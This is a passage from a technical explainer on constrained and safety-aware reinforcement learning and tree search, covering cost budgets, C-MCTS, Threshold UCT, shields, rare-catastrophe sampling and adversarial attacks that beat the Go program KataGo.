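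Penalties also have a less obvious drawback, which Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain with a corridor that ends in a staircase. The action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. But the network uses the same weights for the corridor and the staircase, so the probability also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. If *n* actions start out equally likely, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most

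$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where *K* adds up the effects of all the training steps so far. With ten actions and *K* = 3, the probability drops from 0.1 to at most 0.005. The experiments used agents that learn without search, but a prior near zero would harm AlphaZero too, because PUCT hardly visits such moves.

Masking illegal actions requires a reliable source of rules, which MuZero has only at the root of its search tree, where the real game supplies the legal moves. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned that some actions never occur. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, therefore warns that MuZero does not by itself guarantee that constraints are met.

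Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network with a true mask while also teaching it to predict which actions were valid. When they replaced the mask with the network's predictions, the score fell from 43.9 to 43.2. A loss of about 2% is small in a game, but if the mask protects people or equipment, any wrong prediction can cause an accident.

### Dead ends

A car ten metres from a wall and heading straight for it at 100 km/h will hit it whatever the driver does. In a dead end like this, masking the bad actions doesn't help because no others are left, so the program has to avoid reaching the state.

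Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023) dealt with dead ends when they trained a MuZero agent to allocate memory on one of Google's AI chips (*Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The chip has a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. Each time a program uses a piece of data, the agent can copy it into fast memory, keep it there from an earlier use, or leave it in slow memory. The reward is the time the choice should save. The largest test program needed 16,490 of these decisions.

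Some pieces of data belong to groups that must be either all in fast memory or all in slow memory. If the agent puts the first member of a group in fast memory and then fills the remaining space, a later member cannot be placed. In the basic version of the game, the agent then loses everything it has earned.

This makes it hard to learn which decision was wrong. Suppose the agent places the first member at step 100 and gets stuck at step 900. Hundreds of decisions used up the space. Most would have been fine on their own, but all of them lead to a return of zero.

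The solution relies on the fact that data can always be left in slow memory unless another member of its group is already in fast memory. So if no group is split between past and future decisions, the agent can finish the game by leaving everything else in slow memory. The program saves the game at such a point. If the agent later reaches a dead end, the program returns to the save, leaves the whole group that caused the dead end in slow memory, saves again and continues. The agent loses only the reward it has earned since the save, so the penalty falls closer to the decisions that caused the problem.

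Wang and colleagues call this mechanism Drop-backup, where "backup" means a saved game, not the passing of values up the search tree.

They tested the agent on 60 machine-learning programs, training it from scratch for up to 24 hours on each, and compared it with the hand-written rules in Google's compiler:

| Measure | Agent alone | Better of agent and compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran faster | 33 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
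| Average gain in speed | 0.59% | 4.05% |
| Largest gain | 87% | 87% |
| Worst result, relative to the compiler | 49% of its speed | Same speed |

The second column is the one that matters in practice, because anyone using the agent can run both and keep the faster result. The agent's failures seem to come more from the reward than from the constraints. Measuring the real running time after every game would have taken too long, so the agent trained on an estimate of the time saved. For the three programs with the worst results, this estimate did not track the real running time well.

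Drop-backup suits a design problem because the chip does not run the program until the plan is complete, but a reservoir operator can't go back to last week's water level. With an exact simulator, a search could look for dead ends before acting. It would mark a state as dead if every action there breaks a rule or leads to a dead state, then mask the actions that lead to it. If chance is involved and the rule allows no exceptions, the search would have to check every outcome of an action, since a single dead one is enough to rule it out.

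### A budget for the whole episode

Some limits apply to a total. A robot may have a fixed amount of battery charge for a mission, and a delivery company may accept a few late parcels a day. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost to each step of an MDP and a limit Δ, the cost budget:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le \Delta.$$

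Both totals are expected values, so the policy has to stay within the budget on average, not every time.

Suppose the gambler with two turns left counts running out of money as a cost of 1 and sets a budget of 0.05 for her expected cost. In most CMDPs costs can add up, but she can run out only once, so her expected cost is the probability of ruin. In both of the plans that matter here, she plays safe on the first turn. Under the bold plan, she then takes the risky bet whatever happened. Under the careful plan, she takes it only if she won the first turn, because with 3 units she can lose 2 and still have money left.

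| Plan | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.76 | 0 |
| Bold | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Coin toss between them | 1.78 | 0.05 |

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Subtracting the cost from the reward with a weight λ and solving an ordinary MDP may not produce a plan that uses the budget without exceeding it. The careful plan scores 1.76 for any λ, and the bold plan scores 1.80 − 0.1λ. If λ is 0.3, the bold plan scores higher, at 1.77, but has twice the permitted cost. If λ is 0.5, the careful plan scores higher and leaves the budget unused. At exactly 0.4 the plans tie, and the score doesn't favor a plan within the budget over one that exceeds it.

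*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. Even the best possible weight, used as a fixed penalty, doesn't generally solve the constrained problem.

Finding a good weight is also difficult. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a weight has no meaning on its own, because it only sets an exchange rate between quantities that may have different units. If the gambler counted her winnings in cents, the critical weight would be 40 instead of 0.4. The penalised score does not include the budget of 0.05, and a budget of 0.02 would give the same critical weight.

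The gambler's best plan is the coin toss, which uses exactly the budget. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never randomises, but *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is not true in general with a cost budget.

This is a problem for AlphaZero, which can't mix two moves in a match because it always plays the most visited one. Its random draws in training don't help, because visit counts depend on the values the search has found and how long it has run, not on how much of the budget is left. If the gambler uses a fixed plan, the best she can do is 1.76.

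A weight that changes can do better than a fixed one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adjusts the weights while the agent is acting. The gambler's weight would rise after a period of bold play and fall after a period of careful play. Over many evenings, it would move back and forth around 0.4, and she would play boldly about half the time.

CC-POMCP, a tree search that Lee and colleagues published in 2018, also changes the weight, but does so during the search. After each simulation, it raises the weight λ if the estimated cost at the root is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below. The weight may take a long time to settle, and until it does, the search uses simulations on plans that are too risky or too cautious. Two later methods avoid this problem.

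### C-MCTS: learning the cost in advance

Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, move the work of tuning the weight to a training phase before the agent is used. They assume that two simulators are available. One is accurate but too slow for planning during operation, and the other is fast but less accurate. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a weight λ, plan with the penalised reward, and record what happens in the accurate simulator.
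2. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit and lower it if it was below. Repeat until the cost is just under the limit.
3. Use all the recordings, including those made with the wrong weights, to train several neural networks to predict the future cost of each action. Together they form the safety critic.
4. Test the agent with the new critic. If it still exceeds the limit, collect more data and train again.

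The recordings made with the wrong weights are useful because they include outcomes on both sides of the limit. A critic trained only on safe behavior would have to extrapolate to estimate how harmful unsafe actions are.

During operation, the agent plans with the fast simulator and needs no weight. Before adding an action to its tree, the search sums the cost already incurred on the path and the cost that the critic predicts, and it drops the action if the total exceeds the limit. With a limit of 1 and a path cost of 0.6, for example, it drops an action with a predicted cost of 0.5 and keeps one with 0.3 (ignoring the discount). The rest of the search is ordinary MCTS.

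If the networks in the critic disagree too much about an action, the search ignores their prediction and keeps the action. The check therefore doesn't apply to the least familiar actions, which seem to need it most. In one experiment, a strict threshold for disagreement made the search ignore most predictions, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. With a looser threshold, it stayed within the limit.

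The main test was Rocksample, in which a rover crosses a grid and collects rocks. It gains 10 points for each good rock and loses 10 for each bad one. The rover can check a rock with a noisy sensor, but each use adds 1 to a discounted total that may not exceed 1 on average. The table compares C-MCTS with a version of CC-POMCP that used about a thousand times as many simulations per decision.

| Grid | CC-POMCP, 1,048,576 simulations | C-MCTS, 1,024 simulations |
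|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.0 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

C-MCTS also exceeded the limit in fewer episodes, although its average cost was closer to the limit. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the critic, and each C-MCTS simulation needs extra computation to evaluate the critic. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because one program was in Python and the other in C++.

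The second test shows why it helps to learn the cost separately. An agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid where wind sometimes pushes it downwards, and it must never enter an unsafe square. The fast simulator used for planning had no wind. The simulator for training the critic had wind with a probability of 0.25, and the real probability was 0.3. C-MCTS still never entered an unsafe square. But the critic depends on its own simulator. When the team trained the critic on Rocksample with a simulator that greatly overestimated the accuracy of the sensor, the agent relied too heavily on its measurements and exceeded the limit more often.

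C-MCTS also tends towards caution. If the critic underestimates an action's cost, the agent tries the action in training and the data correct the mistake, but if the critic overestimates the cost, the search drops the action and the agent may never find out that it was fine. In the gambler's case, an accurate critic would rule out the risky bet after a failed safe bet, because the risky bet's expected cost of 0.5 is far above 0.05. She would follow the careful plan and leave her budget unused.

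### Threshold UCT: planning with curves

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, need neither a weight nor a critic. For every state and action in the tree, their search stores a curve showing the best expected reward for each level of expected cost. Such a curve consists of straight segments, so it's enough to store its corners. The gambler's problem is small enough to follow every step:

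1. Compute the curves at the end. After a failed safe bet, she has 2 units and one turn left. The corners, written as (cost, reward), are (0, 0.8) for playing safe and (0.5, 1) for the risky bet. After a successful safe bet, she can't be ruined, so the only corner is (0, 1).
2. Pass the curves up the tree. The search averages over the outcomes of the first safe bet, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and adds the unit that a success earns. The corners for the safe bet are (0, 1.76) and (0.1, 1.80).
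3. Drop inferior options. Taking the risky bet first gives (0.5, 1.5), which costs more and earns less, so it disappears from the curve.
4. Choose an action. The budget of 0.05 lies halfway between the corners at 0 and 0.1, so the search mixes them equally. Both begin with the safe bet, so she plays safe.
5. Update the budget. If the bet succeeds, the new budget is 0, because no cost can occur any more. If it fails, the new budget is 0.25, since that happens only one time in five and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.
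6. Choose again. After a failure, 0.25 lies halfway between the corners at 0 and 0.5, so she tosses a coin between the safe and the risky bet.

Her overall probability of ruin is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, exactly the budget, and her expected gain is 1.78.

The same steps work in larger problems, where the curves are estimates that improve as the search continues. During simulations, an exploration bonus raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions. If no action fits the budget, the search picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

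Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Kurečka and colleagues give an example where the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. An action leads with equal probability to a state where the cost is always 1 or to one where the agent can choose how much cost to risk. The first state already contributes 0.5 to the expected cost, so the agent should incur no cost in the second. CC-POMCP instead keeps a limit of 0.5 in both states. It incurs an expected cost of 0.5 in the second state, which brings the total to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

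Kurečka and colleagues proved that, if some policy meets the budget, Threshold UCT can keep any overshoot arbitrarily small with enough simulations per decision. The theorem does not give the number needed.

The search was tested on three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a maze with traps that may destroy it. In SoftAvoid, each trap adds a fixed cost instead. In Manhattan, an agent drives between 250 junctions with realistic random travel times and decides which repair jobs to accept. Each job earns a reward of 1, and finishing late costs 0.1. The table shows, for the longest thinking time, the share of test settings in which the average cost over 300 runs stayed within the limit.

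| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small mazes | 78% | 59% |
| Avoid, large mazes | 76% | 77% |
| SoftAvoid, small mazes | 96% | 92% |
| SoftAvoid, large mazes | 81% | 91% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% |

CC-POMCP looks safer in Manhattan because it refused almost every job, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. A method designed to go right up to the limit will also slightly exceed it in some tests by chance. Threshold UCT met the limit in every Manhattan setting under a looser criterion that allowed an excess of up to 0.05, but that is a third of the smallest positive limit tested, 0.15.

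RAMCP, an older search that ignores costs until it has built its tree, met the strict limit in only 25% of the Manhattan settings.

Updating whole curves takes time, so Threshold UCT ran fewer than half as many simulations as CC-POMCP on the large mazes. Threshold UCT also has no neural networks, but Kurečka and colleagues plan to train networks to predict the curves, which would bring the method closer to AlphaZero. RAlph and ConstrainedZero already combine learning with constrained search, but they limit the probability of failure instead of an expected cost. Kurečka and colleagues did not compare Threshold UCT with C-MCTS.

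### Constraints that allow no breaches

A policy can meet an expected budget and still go far over it in a single episode. If a delivery company allows one late parcel a day on average, it can be on time for nine days and deliver ten parcels late on the tenth. Even if the gambler uses Threshold UCT perfectly, she loses all her money on one evening in twenty. One response is to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, though this still allows some breaches. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) mentions a 2025 tree search that uses such a limit.

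If costs can't be negative, an expected budget of zero rules out breaches, because the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trains agents for this case without search, by adjusting the network's policy in small steps.

A weakness of constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older method, is that while the policy still exceeds its cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes whichever small step reduces the cost most. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action is dangerous and another is useful and harmless. The quickest way to reduce the cost may be to stop entering the room, and CPO may then never learn to enter it and take the useful action.

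SB-TRPO demands only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction that a small step can achieve, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. Each new policy has to satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) - c^*\bigr),$$

where *J* with the subscript *c* is the expected cost and *c*\* is the lowest cost that one small step can reach. If the current cost is 8, the best step would bring it down to 4, and β is 0.75, the new cost must be at most 5.

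Wagner and colleagues prove that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, these steps reduce the cost to its lowest possible level in the limit. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best possible at that cost. If a policy without breaches exists, the expected cost therefore approaches zero. The proof assumes that every step solves the problem above exactly, which a neural network trained on samples can't do. For the practical version, they prove only that a sufficiently small step reduces the cost, and that it doesn't reduce the reward if the two goals don't conflict at that point. This result assumes exact gradients, meaning that the program can compute without error which changes to the policy help. Neither proof guarantees that the agent is safe during training or after any particular amount of it.

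The experiments used simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The table gives the share of episodes with no breaches.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 100% |
| Car, driving in a circle | 99% | 99% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 99% |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 79% | 77% |
| Car, pushing a box | 71% | 93% |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 68% | 86% |
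| Car, reaching goals | 66% | 82% |

CPO was safer on the last three tasks, but its average reward was negative, while SB-TRPO's was positive. Both had a cost limit of zero but exceeded it in at least one episode in ten on most of the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute these violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates.

They also recommend safeguards that operate while the agent is in use. One option is a shield, a separate program that looks ahead and replaces an unsafe action before the agent takes it. Like AlphaZero's search, a shield usually needs an accurate model of the environment.

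## Why can a strong system still miss a rare catastrophe?

C-MCTS and Threshold UCT can limit a harm only if it appears in their simulations or training data. A rare disaster may appear in neither, and a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be badly wrong about it. The error can come from AlphaZero's objective, the way its search samples chance events, the averages the search keeps, or the positions the network trains on.

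### One scale for everything

AlphaZero maximises its average result, and the worst result it can record is −1. This does no harm in chess, because one lost game is as bad as another. But suppose a fast way of running a plant works 999 times in 1,000 and destroys the plant once, while a slow way works 990 times and produces nothing the other ten. If a success counts +1, no output 0 and destruction −1, the fast way averages 0.998 and the slow way 0.99, so AlphaZero would learn the fast way. If losing the plant is as bad as 1,000 successes are good, destruction should count −1,000, which lowers the fast way's average to −0.001 and makes the slow way better.

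The operator could set the reward for a catastrophe to −1,000. But the network's value output can't go below −1, so she would have to divide every reward by 1,000, and a success would then count for only 0.001. If the network valued a success the same as producing nothing, the squared error would be one millionth, which training would hardly correct. The agent might learn to keep the plant standing but learn very little about how to run it. MuZero's min-max normalisation has a similar problem. Once a search tree contains a value of −1,000, two ordinary actions worth 0.5 and 0.9 end up about 0.0004 apart after rescaling, and the exploration bonus outweighs the difference.

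Counting the catastrophe separately from the reward lets the reward keep its own scale, and the operator limits the probability of catastrophe instead of setting a penalty for it. But the limit does little good if the search underestimates that probability.

### Disasters that no simulation draws

Suppose an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, and the search runs 800 simulations through it. The probability that none of them contains the disaster is

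$$0.999^{800} \approx 0.45.$$

Suppose an action leads to disaster one time in 1,000, and a search simulates it 800 times. In about 45% of searches, no simulation hits the disaster and the action looks safe. In another 36%, exactly one does, which gives a reasonable estimate of the risk. In the remaining 19%, the search overestimates the risk by a factor of at least 2.5. If the disaster is worth −1,000 and every other outcome 0.5, the action's true value is about −0.5, but the search would estimate it at 0.5, about −0.75, or about −2 or lower.

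AlphaZero uses 800 simulations per position in training, and each action gets only a share of them. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to disaster, a search that visits it 100 times will miss the disaster 90% of the time. Progressive widening makes this worse because it limits how many different outcomes the tree can hold. With *k* = 1 and α = 0.5, the tree holds only 28 different outcomes after 800 visits, and there is a 97% chance that the disaster is not among them.

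Training partly makes up for a search that misses a rare disaster. If the disaster occurs in one game in 1,000, a training run as long as AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would include it about 44,000 times, and the value network can learn an average that includes the risk even when the current search never samples it. A disaster that occurs once in 100 million games would probably not appear in the run at all.

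When there are few possible outcomes and the program knows their probabilities, it can add them all to the tree and find the disaster with one evaluation. When there are too many to add, it can use importance sampling, which draws the dangerous outcomes more often than they really occur and gives them less weight. Here the program might draw the disaster with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, multiply its value by 0.01, and multiply every other outcome's value by 1.11. The 800 simulations would then contain about 80 disasters. The disaster's true contribution to the average is −1, and the typical error in estimating it is 1.1 with ordinary sampling and 0.11 with importance sampling.

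Importance sampling is a good remedy for risks that someone has already identified. It requires knowing which outcomes to draw more often and how likely they really are. A blackout in a power grid may come from three ordinary faults in a row. The designer would have to raise the probability of each, and a fault that nobody thought of would stay as rare as before. Importance sampling can even make the estimate erratic if the program draws a dangerous outcome less often than it really happens, because the few draws that do occur get very large weights. A learned model doesn't help find the danger if its training data contain no disaster, because it would give the event a probability near zero.

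### Traps behind a good average

A catastrophe can also be rare in a game without chance, for example when a move loses to only one of 30 possible replies. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied "shallow traps", moves that let the opponent force a win within a few turns. Such traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmasters' games. Minimax finds them because it checks every reply. UCT, the classic version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), could not identify them in chess and spent much of its time searching far deeper than necessary.

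Part of the reason is that the search values a move by averaging the results of its simulations. Suppose a move has averaged 0.5 over 90 simulations, and the next one finds a reply that wins immediately for the opponent. Minimax would lower the move's value to −1 at once, but the average falls only to 0.48. If the best safe move is worth 0.2, the search needs 23 simulations of the winning reply before the trap looks worse than the safe move. A search that ends before then may well play the trap, because it plays the move with the most visits.

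Finding the reply in the first place can take far longer. UCT's bonus for a neglected move grows with the logarithm of the total number of visits. If a move's average is 0.5 below the leader's and *C* = 1, the search will have tried it about *k* times after

$$n \approx e^{k/4}$$

simulations. It takes about 150 simulations to try the move 20 times, and 22,000 to try it 40 times. Now suppose there is a second choice of this kind one level up, so that the search has to pass through one neglected move to reach the other. Giving the lower position its 150 visits would take about 10 to the power of 16 simulations.

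*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs trees in which these delays compound at every level. At each step, the agent can stop for a known reward or continue. The reward for stopping shrinks with each step, except at the last step, where it is largest. For a tree of depth *D*, UCT can need a number of simulations given by *D* − 1 nested exponentials. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT eventually finds the best move still holds, but on such a tree this may take longer than the age of the universe. Coquelin and Munos designed these trees to mislead UCT at every step, and few real problems are likely to be as hard for it.

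AlphaZero's PUCT rule recovers faster because its exploration bonus grows with the square root of the visits instead of their logarithm. But the bonus also depends on the network's prior. If the network gives the winning reply a prior of 0.001, and the opponent's other replies are valued 0.5 higher than an untried one, the search first tries the winning reply after about 160,000 visits to that position. The search can therefore miss the trap if the network has never learned the pattern, though a network that has learned it can direct the search there at once.

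In games with exact rules, two methods can partly solve this problem with little computation. When the search reaches the end of a game, the program can mark that result as proven and pass it up the tree, as minimax does, instead of averaging it with the network's estimates. In the example, a single simulation would then rule out the move. The program can also check every short line before it starts the main search. With 35 legal moves per position, looking three moves ahead means checking about 43,000 positions, which AlphaZero's machine could have evaluated in about half a second. Neither method helps with a trap that takes 20 moves to play out.

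### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

Self-play trains the network on positions that its own games reach. Even millions of these games do not guarantee that a program can withstand a clever opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by defeating KataGo, the strongest open Go program.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. The adversary started from random weights and used AlphaZero's method with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose KataGo's replies.

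The adversary uses a strange strategy that loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring. In Go, a connected group is captured when it has no empty points left next to it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. With 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, KataGo lost 97% of its games against the adversary. Even with ten million simulations, it lost 72% of them. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other strong programs without a computer's help.

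David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information crosses the board only by passing from each point to its neighbours. A natural way to count a group's empty points is for each stone to add its own to the total it receives and pass the sum on. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round, so the same points are counted twice. A method that handles rings would be harder to learn, and Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn such a method. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

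### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions that already contained such rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried two defences of their own. One was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The other was a new Go program with a transformer, a network in which any point on the board can exchange information directly with any other. The table gives the results of the ring attacks, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work.

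| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against attacks the program had trained on. After the nine rounds, the final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but at 512 simulations per move it lost 81% of its games to a new one trained with less than 5% as much computation. The new rings look much like the old ones to a human player, but the defended network did not generalise from one to the next. Longer search helped in this case, reducing the same adversary's win rate to 4% at 4,096 simulations.

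The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since an opponent with the same strengths and habits gives the program little incentive to explore. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, thought the training data mattered more, because ring fights vary greatly in their size, their surroundings and the groups inside them, and ordinary games contain too few of them to learn from.

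Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move. Wu found that the network's raw output in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the repetition rule. The choice of version makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and a longer search corrects it more easily than the ring mistakes.

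Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. But the games were recorded attacks on another network, and Tseng and colleagues' experiments show that a fixed attack is much easier to stop than an adversary that can train against the defence.

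KataGo now has a transformer network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights with the same amount of search. These gains are in ordinary positions, and Tseng and colleagues' measurements stop at May 2024, so it is unclear how the new network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

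People can also beat KataGo with more conventional play if they get a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it two games to one in a match (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수*). He started with two extra stones (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*). That handicap gives some idea of KataGo's lead over the best human in normal play, but the lead is a poor guide to its worst mistakes, because KataGo also loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

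### Mistakes that both sides share

Exposing such mistakes in Go takes an adversary because nobody can compute the best move, but in small games a solver can check every move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used solvers to judge AlphaZero at Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it, along with everything below and to the right of it. The player who has to take the top left square loses.

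AlphaZero made no mistakes on square Chomp boards in the games examined, possibly because these boards have a simple winning plan. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such plan is known for rectangular boards in general. The table covers 60 self-play games for each game and program, from three training runs, and also includes a version that received the solver's best moves for some positions during training.

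| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero: games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AlphaZero: correct moves | 79% | 61% | 47% |
| AlphaZero: correct moves in random positions | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| With solver's help: games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| With solver's help: correct moves | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| With solver's help: correct moves in random positions | 77% | 100% | 83% |

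On the rectangular boards, AlphaZero's first move was wrong. The paper describes its play as strong, which fits Connect Four better than Chomp, where it found the right move less than half the time. Some of the Connect Four mistakes may be harmless, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and a slower winning move may count as wrong.

In Connect Four, a solver found 814 positions where the player to move would lose against perfect play. That player still won 117 of them (14%) because the opponent missed the winning line, and training then records these positions as wins. If both sides share a blind spot, self-play can't correct it, and the mistake can't be seen in the results.

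The last column of the table also shows that a program can play perfectly from the starting position and still make mistakes in other positions. With the solver's help, the program played all 60 games on the larger board without a mistake but chose wrongly in about one random position in six. Kong and colleagues suggest that this happens because a program that always plays well rarely sees the positions that follow a mistake. They tested only 34 to 56 random positions per game and did not vary the amount of search, so the experiments don't show how much of the problem a longer search would remove.

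Two leading programs for Awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, had a reputation for almost perfect play. When researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases, according to *Analysing KataGo* (2024).

### When the failures are real

KataGo could learn about rings by losing games, which used only computation, but an agent that learns from real failures suffers the consequences of each one. To be 95% sure that an action causes disaster less than once in 1,000 times, someone has to take it about 3,000 times without a disaster. At one decision a day, that would take more than eight years. Estimating the risk to within about a third requires observing around ten disasters.

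As an agent learns to avoid a disaster, examples of it become rare in its training data. AlphaZero trains on its latest million games. If one game in 1,000 ends in disaster, those games include about 1,000 examples, but once the agent has cut the rate to one in a million, they include about one. The network may then gradually forget what it learned about the danger and have to learn it again. A practical remedy is to keep the failures in the training data permanently, or to start some simulated episodes just before them, as KataGo's training does with rings. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo still beat its earlier opponents. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a training window long enough to include games from every round.

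A simulator can produce as many failures as training needs, but it is likely to be least accurate about them, because engineers can check it against thousands of normal days and perhaps only one or two accidents.

### Search that accounts for uncertainty

The search can also track how reliable its values are. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Vadocz and others, 2025) attaches an uncertainty to the network's estimate at each new leaf and passes it up the tree with the value. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience would reduce it, unlike the uncertainty of a dice roll.

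One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their estimates differ. If three networks value action A at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and action B at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, both actions average 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for A and 0.44 for B. An ordinary search that uses only the average rates the two actions equally, while a more cautious search can subtract the standard deviation from the average and choose A.

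Epistemic MCTS favours uncertain actions during training in order to explore. It learned to write programs in a very simple machine language from much less experience than ordinary AlphaZero needed. It also solved versions of Deep Sea, a test in which the agent must make a long series of correct moves before it finds any reward, while ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero almost always failed. These are good results for finding rare rewards, but to avoid rare disasters, the agent must use the same uncertainty estimates to steer away from uncertain actions. It can't seek and avoid the same action at once, so it would have to explore in a simulator and be cautious in the real world.

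Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a good warning when they fill a gap in the data differently, but not when they have all learned the same faulty shortcut. Wu tried several independently built Go programs on ring positions and found that they all misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo did. An ensemble of such networks would have agreed on the wrong evaluation.

### Shields

A shield, the kind of safeguard that replaces unsafe actions before the agent takes them, doesn't depend on the network's estimates at all. Engineers compute it in advance from a model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of every outcome:

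1. Mark the failure states.
2. Work backwards from them, as the gambler did from her last turn, but compute the lowest possible probability of ever reaching a failure state instead of the highest expected reward.
3. During operation, block every action for which this probability is above a threshold, and let the search choose among the rest.

This calculation gives a disaster with a probability of one in 1,000 exactly that weight, so sampling cannot miss it. For the gambler with two turns left, a shield with a threshold of zero blocks the risky bet while she has 2 units and allows it once she has 3, so she follows the careful plan.

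The threshold applies to one decision at a time, so small risks can add up. An agent that accepts a risk of one in 1,000 at each of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of disaster.

The shield's other weak point is its model. The model needs only the features that matter for safety, such as a reservoir's water level to the nearest ten centimetres, so nobody has to write down every state, which would be impossible for a game like Go. Someone then has to verify that this coarse model allows for everything the real system can do. If it leaves out the possibility of a stuck floodgate, the shield's guarantee doesn't cover that case. A shield with an outdated model can fail as AlphaZero's search did when the gaps in the maze had moved, and it may also block the safe way round.

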